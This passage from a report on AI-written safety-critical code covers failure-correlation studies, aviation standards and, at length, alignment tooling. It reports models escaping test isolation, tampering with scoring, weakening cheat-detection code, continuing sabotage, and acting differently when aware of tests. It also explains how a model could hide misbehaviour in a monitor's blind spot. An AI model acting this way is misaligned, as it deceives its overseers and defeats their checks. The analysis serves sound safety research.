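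| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if versions were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but again different programs failed on the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is much larger than necessary. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

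Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. When they combined the versions in every group of three and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131. But one very bad version accounts for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for a single version would be about 173, and voting would reduce that only to about 136.

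The reason, as the published figures imply, is that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. Whenever a group of three includes two of those 18, they outvote the third version and the group fails on all 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures unique to one version but hardly any of the shared ones. More testing would have weeded out the worst version with less effort.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit on a broader set of 224 programming problems, using twelve models, many of them small or old. On the study's reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, single programs that had passed a few basic tests averaged 0.88, and majority votes among five programs averaged 0.91. This gain was 44 percent of what it would have been if the programs had failed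 independently, and only 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, and programs failed together even more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed size.

Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one may work better than pairing two of the same kind. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI programs with entries to an online programming contest written before AI models were common. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. On one task, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, a mixed pair failed about 407 times less often than a single program, compared with 212 times for two human programs and 119 times for two AI programs. On another task, some mixed pairs failed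 even less often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the cases that were hard for people were easy for the AI models.

These factors are large, but below the 100,000 that independent programs with the same failure rate would have achieved. The estimates are also fragile, because at such low failure rates almost every program in the sample was perfect, and one kind of mistake could account for most of the failures. The tasks were short puzzles, which hardly test for misreadings of a long specification. Such misreadings are probably the most dangerous shared mistakes in a flight-control program.

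It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, as were models from the same developer. Shape of Code suggests that vendors don't need to make AI code perfectly reliable if they can keep their models' mistakes uncorrelated, but nobody has yet shown how to do that.

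*Jas* (2026) recommends testing several versions of a program against each other before release, since any disagreement reveals a defect in at least one. A programmer then has time to investigate and correct the defect, whereas a voting system has to choose an output immediately. Comparing versions misses defects that they all share, so it works best alongside tests derived separately from the requirements.

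### One tested channel and one proved channel

A different kind of pair avoids much of the trouble with shared mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review points to work by Littlewood and John Rushby on systems in which one of two channels may be perfect, meaning that it contains no defect that could ever make it fail. Suppose channel A is a complicated program that tests have shown to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Channel B is simple enough to prove correct, and engineers are 99 percent sure that it is perfect. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so its failure probability per demand is at most

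1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

The calculation assumes only that whether B is perfect is independent of whether A fails on a particular input. Nobody has to estimate how often A and B fail on the same input, because if B is perfect, it never fails, however hard the input is.

The 99 percent is hard to justify because it has to cover mistakes in the specification and the hardware model as well as in the proof. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The records of CompCert and HACL* now provide a little of this data, which is encouraging about proved code but less so about specifications. Since AI has made proofs much less work to produce, this design may become practical in more places.

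### What safety standards ask for

Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, engineers classify each program by the worst harm it could contribute to, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives and Level D software 26. The objectives cover plans, requirements, design, code, tests and records. The standard sets no failure rate for software.

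Much of the work is tracing every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Developers must remove or justify any code they can't trace to a requirement. This would catch some typical AI mistakes, such as adding a feature that nobody asked for.

The standard also requires engineers to base tests on the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a rule opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is off, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two that each make a different condition false. But these tests can't reveal that the rule should also have included a temperature condition.

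IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a continuously operating system must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For software, however, the standard mostly recommends techniques, more strictly at higher levels. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars, with levels from A to D.

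Using recommended techniques does not show that a program meets the target failure rate for its safety level. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what they could claim from following its practices. They suggested treating good practice as evidence that a program may have no dangerous defects, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

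Regulators have long known about this gap. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, responsible for avionics at the British aviation authority, conceding that it could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software. The authority certified the aircraft anyway. Airliners have become very safe since then, which suggests that the process works reasonably well. But the process was combined with skilled teams, cautious designs and pilots who could often recover from a failure, and nobody knows how much each contributed.

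### Where a coding agent fits

DO-178C requires developers to verify code whether a person or a machine wrote it. If they use a tool in place of a required step and don't check its output, they must qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330, by showing evidence that it is trustworthy. For a tool that could insert an error into Level A software, the evidence required is about as demanding as for the software itself. A third standard, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof.

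Regulators have not ruled on most uses of coding agents, but the existing rules seem to apply as follows.

| The agent's job | Who or what checks the result | Likely position under the aviation standards |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code | People review it and test it against the requirements | Allowed without qualifying the agent |
| Writes code | Nobody | Needs the strictest qualification |
| Writes tests | People check the tests against the requirements | Allowed without qualifying the agent |
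| Reviews code in place of a person | Nobody | Needs qualification as a verification tool |
| Writes proofs | A qualified proof checker | Allowed, if people approve the specification |

Today's agents probably can't meet the strictest qualification. A developer would have to trace the tool's behaviour from written requirements to the tool's code, but the billions of numbers inside an AI model have no written requirements. Qualification also applies to only one version of a tool, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

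Qualifying an agent as a reviewer is less demanding, because its mistakes can only leave a defect in place. The developer would still have to state which defects the agent reliably detects. In Anthropic's test, the best model missed six of 21 known logic bugs when it reviewed the code. People miss bugs too, so an agent is a valuable extra reviewer, but this result does not justify removing the human reviewer.

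For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do many of the checks. Even models from different companies often fail on the same inputs. This is a strong reason to reject any claim that a company meets the DO-178C requirement by having one copy of a model review code that another copy wrote.

The same issue arises with tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five AI models write faulty programs and then write tests. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code caught 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written from the task description before any code existed. The researchers deliberately kept hard-to-find faults, so the difference matters more than the low totals. This difference supports aviation's old rule that tests should come from the requirements. An agent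 that writes tests for critical software should not be able to see the code.

Other evidence on AI-written tests is more favourable. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compared Claude's tests with human-written ones by four methods and found Claude's no weaker. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), before trusting a passing test, the person in charge of the agent made it recreate the failure that the test was meant to catch and show that the test then failed. Any project can adopt this check with little effort, whether people or AI write its tests.

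Agents fit the existing rules best when combined with proof, because the developer needs to qualify only the proof checker, not the agent. People must still approve the specification, and engineers must still test the program on the real hardware. The software company AdaCore already sells a product, GNAT Foundry, that combines AI-written code with proof. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026) says that the product "proves every line" of AI-written code with a proof tool called SPARK. This is a supplier's claim, and its value depends on what the proofs establish.

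ISO 26262 has much the same rules for tools. Developers assess whether a tool's mistake could cause a safety problem and how likely they are to notice the mistake. If later checks would almost certainly expose it, the tool needs no qualification.

All this limits how much a company can save. Writing code is usually a small part of the cost of the most critical software. Most of the money goes on requirements, reviews, tests and records, and that work still has to be done even if an agent writes the code in a day. Agents that draft requirements, tests and trace links could save more, but people would then have more material to check.

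### What regulators have said

Most recent guidance concerns AI that operates inside a product, such as a camera system that recognises a runway. Conventional code written by AI is a different problem, because engineers can read, trace and test it line by line, and it does not change unless somebody changes it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in a 2026 paper that a system that learns from data is harder to assure, because its performance depends on that data and engineers may be unable to describe its behaviour fully through requirements.

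EASA made its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as technical guidance that follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, with a second proposal due in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. EASA also invited comments on a new issue of its AI concept paper until August 2026. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate item of work for 2024 to 2027. Rules on coding agents might come from that work, but until then the existing standards apply.

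The position is similar for medical devices and cars. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance covers devices that contain AI. Makers of ordinary device software generally follow IEC 62304, which, like DO-178C, requires a controlled process and does not distinguish between human and AI authors. In the US, car makers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator approves the software in advance, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

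The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products, from smart locks to operating systems. It excludes most aircraft, cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also keep a list of the software components in each product. Since September 2026 they have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most other duties start in December 2027.

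The act makes manufacturers as responsible for AI-written code as for any other code. It sets no limit on defects or failure rates, and it lets manufacturers assess their own compliance for most products. Its main effect on AI-written software may come from the duty to maintain it, because a company that releases ten times as much code will have to find and repair the vulnerabilities in all of it for years.

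There seems to be no public record of a certified aircraft, car or medical device whose safety-critical software was written by AI, though some may exist. DO-178C requires developers to name their coding tools in their plans and records, but they don't have to publish these, and a company whose engineers checked every line would have little reason to announce that AI wrote the code. Regulators could learn more by asking applicants to record exactly where agents wrote code, tests or reviews. They would need such records anyway to judge whether a model had checked its own work.

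## Should AI write the software that keeps AI safe?

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. That probably includes much of its alignment tooling, the software for training, evaluating, monitoring, containing and studying AI models. Having AI write this software is reasonable where people can check the result independently. But alignment tooling is harder to check than most software, because its defects tend to produce believable numbers instead of crashes. A model with its own goals might also insert defects deliberately. Models have done this in experiments, though there seems to be no confirmed case in a company's real tooling.

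### What each part does and how it fails

Reward code scores a model's attempts at a task during training, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the reward code for a programming task gives full marks whenever the test program ends without an error message. A model that makes the test program stop early gets full marks for code that doesn't work, and training teaches it to do it again. Nothing crashes, and the average score rises as the engineers hoped, so they will probably discover the problem only if somebody reads the model's attempts.

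An evaluation harness gives a model a set of tasks and adds up the results. Suppose a model would solve 600 of 1,000 tasks, but the harness cuts off 50 of those attempts for taking too long and counts them as failures. The score is 55 percent instead of 60. A score of zero would prompt somebody to look for a bug, but 55 percent looks plausible. If the tasks measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, the error makes the model look safer than it is.

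A monitor watches what models do and raises alerts. OpenAI describes one that reviews a model's whole run, not just its latest action, and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. If a monitor stops receiving data, it raises no alerts, just as it would if the models were behaving well. Engineers can test for this by regularly feeding it recorded misbehaviour and checking that it raises an alert. They can also make the failure obvious. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI's most capable research models also stop if the system for halting them becomes unavailable.

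Isolation keeps a model under test away from the internet and other systems. A defect in the isolation resembles a security vulnerability because it does no harm until a model finds it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in 2026 the company's models got past such controls and compromised systems outside the test, including some at the AI company Hugging Face.

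Interpretability code examines the numbers inside a model to work out what the model represents or is about to do. Its defects may be the hardest to notice, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A program that reads the wrong layer of the model could still find a plausible pattern there. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the trained numbers in image classifiers with random ones. Some popular methods for highlighting which parts of an image influenced a classifier still produced much the same pictures. This was a flaw in the methods rather than a coding error, but the same test would expose many coding errors too.

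### How much code AI writes at the leading laboratories

In October 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI wrote 90 percent of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average closer to 50 percent of merged lines. In January 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. Nolan (2026) reported similar claims by OpenAI engineers about their own work in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

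The best company-wide figure comes from a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, which found that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the share was in the low single digits in February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a common misreading of the 80 percent figure as a share of engineers.

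The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the same 80 percent despite its title, and reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For every 100 lines an engineer shipped then, there would now be 800, at least 640 of them written by Claude. To read all of Claude's code, an engineer would have to read more than six times as much each day as they shipped in 2024.

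None of these figures separates alignment tooling from other code. Some of that tooling is research code, which may not be in the production codebase.

### Reward code that could read models' reasoning

The best-documented defects in alignment tooling concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only what the model does. But if the reward depends on the reasoning, a model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehave. Companies therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from whatever assigns the reward. Anthropic and OpenAI have both failed to do so, according to two posts by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation: *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating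 inadequate processes* and *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

| Models | Cause | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apparently unclear priorities, not a coding error | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Another technical error | About 8% |
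| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders could read the reasoning | 1.5% |

The 8 percent error went unnoticed through the training of several models, although Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have been enough to find it. If 8 percent of the samples were faulty, the chance of seeing none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error was harder to find, because at a rate of one in 10,000 an inspector would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once.

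OpenAI found its own case by building a tool that detects this kind of mistake and running it on past training runs. It then looked for damage and found that access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a measure of how well people could monitor the models stayed roughly constant. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis and judged that it removed about 80 percent of the concern. The rest is hard to remove because even a tiny effect could matter. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. That is about 15 attempts in a million across all of training (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). In a hypothetical training run of 100 million attempts, the model would be marked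 down 1,500 times for mentioning it, yet OpenAI's overall measures would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

Even so, these defects had modest consequences. Anthropic did not rely much on reading the models' reasoning to argue that they were safe, and Redwood Research thinks the company takes more care with the measures it does rely on. It is more worrying that Anthropic found a smaller version of the problem in Opus 4.6 and did not change its process enough to prevent a larger one. Neither company seems to have said whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty code.

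### Evaluations and monitors with faults

Benchmark audits have found many faulty tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a popular test of programming ability. They flagged 61 percent of the tasks because the tests might reject correct solutions. People had written those tests for real projects, not to grade anyone else's solutions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 audit by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, found the opposite error in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its tasks were deliberately impossible, and the benchmark counted an empty reply as a success, so an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent on the airline tasks.

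A capable model can also exploit a fault in the harness. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes two cases in which the model tampered with the scoring so that it always got full marks. In two others it used unfair methods, such as accessing the correct answers. Anthropic caught these cases, but cheating would be harder to catch if the model scored 70 percent instead of always scoring 100.

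Mistakes in documentation matter here, as they did in the argument over libcrux. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) first implied that people had tried to defeat the company's whole monitoring system. A correction three days later explained that they had attacked only one key component. Without the correction, readers would have had too much confidence in the parts that nobody had attacked.

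### Accidental and deliberate defects

Most people who reason about software reliability assume that defects are accidents. A typing error may make a program that monitors an AI model too strict or too lax, and heavy use soon exposes the errors that cause failures most often. A model trying to escape oversight would favour errors that make the model look safe and put them where tests rarely reach.

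Suppose a coding error makes a monitor miss 1 percent of what models do. The monitor still detects 99 percent of misbehaviour that happens at random, but a model that can identify the gap can confine its misbehaviour to that 1 percent and avoid detection entirely. Bishop and Bloomfield's upper bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to this case, because it assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same. More testing won't reveal a defect if the condition that triggers it is absent from every test.

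A model can produce lopsided errors without any hidden goal. Redwood Research argues that today's models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check. If training penalises the defects that checks catch, the remaining defects will tend to be ones the checks miss. An example is a reward function that leaks a model's reasoning, since the program runs normally and passes every ordinary test.

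*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984 by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, is the classic account of a deliberate defect. It describes a compiler altered to recognise the program that checks passwords and add a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so Thompson also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source. Every later compiler would still contain them, and nobody could find them by reading the source of any program involved.

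AI models now have a similar role in making their successors. They write training code, generate training data and grade other models' work. In *Subliminal Learning*, from 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although nothing in the lists referred to them. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model. The experiment shows that people can't always find an inherited trait by reading the data, though it falls far short of showing that a model could pass on a plan.

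In a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler recommended a defence against Thompson's trick, which is to compile the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless the unrelated compiler has the same trick. Code from two AI models can't be compared this exactly, because they will write different code for the same task. Having a model from another company review the code still helps. The two models may make the same unintentional mistakes, but a deliberate defect would get past review only if the reviewer missed it or chose to let it through.

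Companies already face some risk that an employee will sabotage their software, and they usually require another person to approve each change. AI concentrates this risk. One saboteur among a thousand engineers writes roughly a thousandth of the code, but if the model that writes 80 percent of the code has a harmful goal, all of that code is suspect.

### What tests of current models show

The clearest evidence links faulty reward code to deliberate sabotage. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken that code about 12 percent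 of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that allowed cheating, so the figure does not describe models that companies release. But the experiment shows how an accidental defect in one part of the tooling could lead to deliberate defects in another.

Anthropic has also tested released models by giving them the record of a task in which somebody had already taken small steps to compromise research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was also much more likely than the others to act in ways that did not match its stated reasoning. These results give little indication of how often a model would start such sabotage by itself, but they suggest that a more capable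 model is not necessarily more trustworthy.

A low sabotage rate in tests would be reassuring only if models behaved the same way in real work. By the usual rule, 30,000 tests without sabotage would give 95 percent confidence that a model sabotages fewer than one task in 10,000. The rule fails if the model can recognise the tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from one audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

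A model that recognizes a test may behave either better or worse than it would in real work. When Anthropic recreated several incidents from 2026 in simulation, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated. Such a model might behave better in real work than in tests. A model that was hiding something would behave worse in real work, and evidence that a model recognized the test can't distinguish the two cases.

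In April Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. Redwood Research disputes this. By September Anthropic itself had become less confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing the recent incidents. The evidence does not show that current models are sabotaging alignment tooling, but it is too weak to rule out occasional sabotage.

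### The case for relying on AI

Writing this software without AI would also carry safety risks. Companies train new models every few months, and each one needs new evaluations and monitors. If AI speeds up everything except the development of these tools, they will fall behind. A monitor that is ready six months after its model provides no protection during those months.

Human engineers also write faulty tooling. People wrote the SWE-bench tests, and Anthropic exposed Opus 4's reasoning when AI still wrote only a small part of the company's code. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were writing training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a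 couple of weeks. AI agents are well suited to such tedious checks because they can repeat them every night.

Redwood Research also suggests a simple automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a record of a model's work and checks whether the score changes. An agent could write and run this test for thousands of training tasks, and a person could confirm any failure in minutes. It doesn't matter much who wrote the test as long as people occasionally plant a leak and check that the test finds it.

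AI can also make old tooling easier to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A company could use such models to replace many separate pieces of reward code with one small shared component that people can read in full. The shared component would be a single point of failure, so it would need much more careful review than the code it replaced.

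These arguments support using AI to write tooling and search it for defects, but not leaving the final judgement to AI. In September, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time was still well below its human researchers and engineers.

### Proof as a foundation for AI safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people could use powerful AI without trusting it if they accepted only programs that come with a proof of safety. The AI would do the difficult work of finding the program and the proof, and a small, trusted checker would accept or reject them. Their plan includes hardware that runs only programs with the required proof. Because nobody knows how to prove much about a neural network with billions of numbers, they also hoped that AI could turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program.

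*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, from 2024, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a broader family of such designs with three components:

- a world model, which predicts how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model

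For a system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe the lines, generators and demand. The specification might require that no line carries more current than it can bear. The verifier would have to prove that every action the system could take keeps each line within its limit. The guarantee may be a probability, such as fewer than one overload in a million years.

The main objection is that most harms are much harder to specify than an overloaded line. To prove that a chatbot never helps anyone commit fraud, someone would have to define fraud precisely and predict what people will do with each answer. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson made a related objection about the world model. Nobody has a model of the human body accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

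Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the world model and the specification are difficult to build. Their approach is most convincing for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings. Even for ordinary programs, people have found gaps between what was specified and what was intended, which suggests that the approach will be slow to spread beyond such systems.

Alignment tooling is a better target, because some of its most important requirements have nothing to do with harm in the world. The rule that a grader must never see a model's reasoning is easy to state exactly. Write g(x) for what the grader receives from a record x. For any two records a and b that differ only in the reasoning,

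g(a) = g(b)

This resembles the theorem that programs running on seL4 can't read each other's data without permission. A proof about the compiled machine code, like the later one for seL4, would also address Thompson's worry about the compiler. But Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, which the grader has to see. Training could therefore still teach the models to hide their thoughts without violating the theorem.

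### Safety cases

Even where proof is impossible, a company can still be required to explain why it believes a system is safe. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power.

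Under the guidelines, several senior managers review the argument, and each can veto the run, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Engineers must also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as writing training data or grading other models. Tracing these uses would help against a flaw that passes from one model to the next.

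In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. EconoTimes reports that the company had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic runs a 24-hour review before wide internal use of a new model as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day is enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but probably not one that does so rarely.

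A safety case depends on the tools that produce its evidence. Suppose it needs five tools to work, and each has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious undetected defect. If the defects are unrelated, the chance that all five work is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. But if the same AI model wrote all five, a shared mistake could undermine every part of the argument at once.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. These assessors could test the tooling as well as the models, for example by secretly breaking an evaluation and measuring how long OpenAI staff take to notice.
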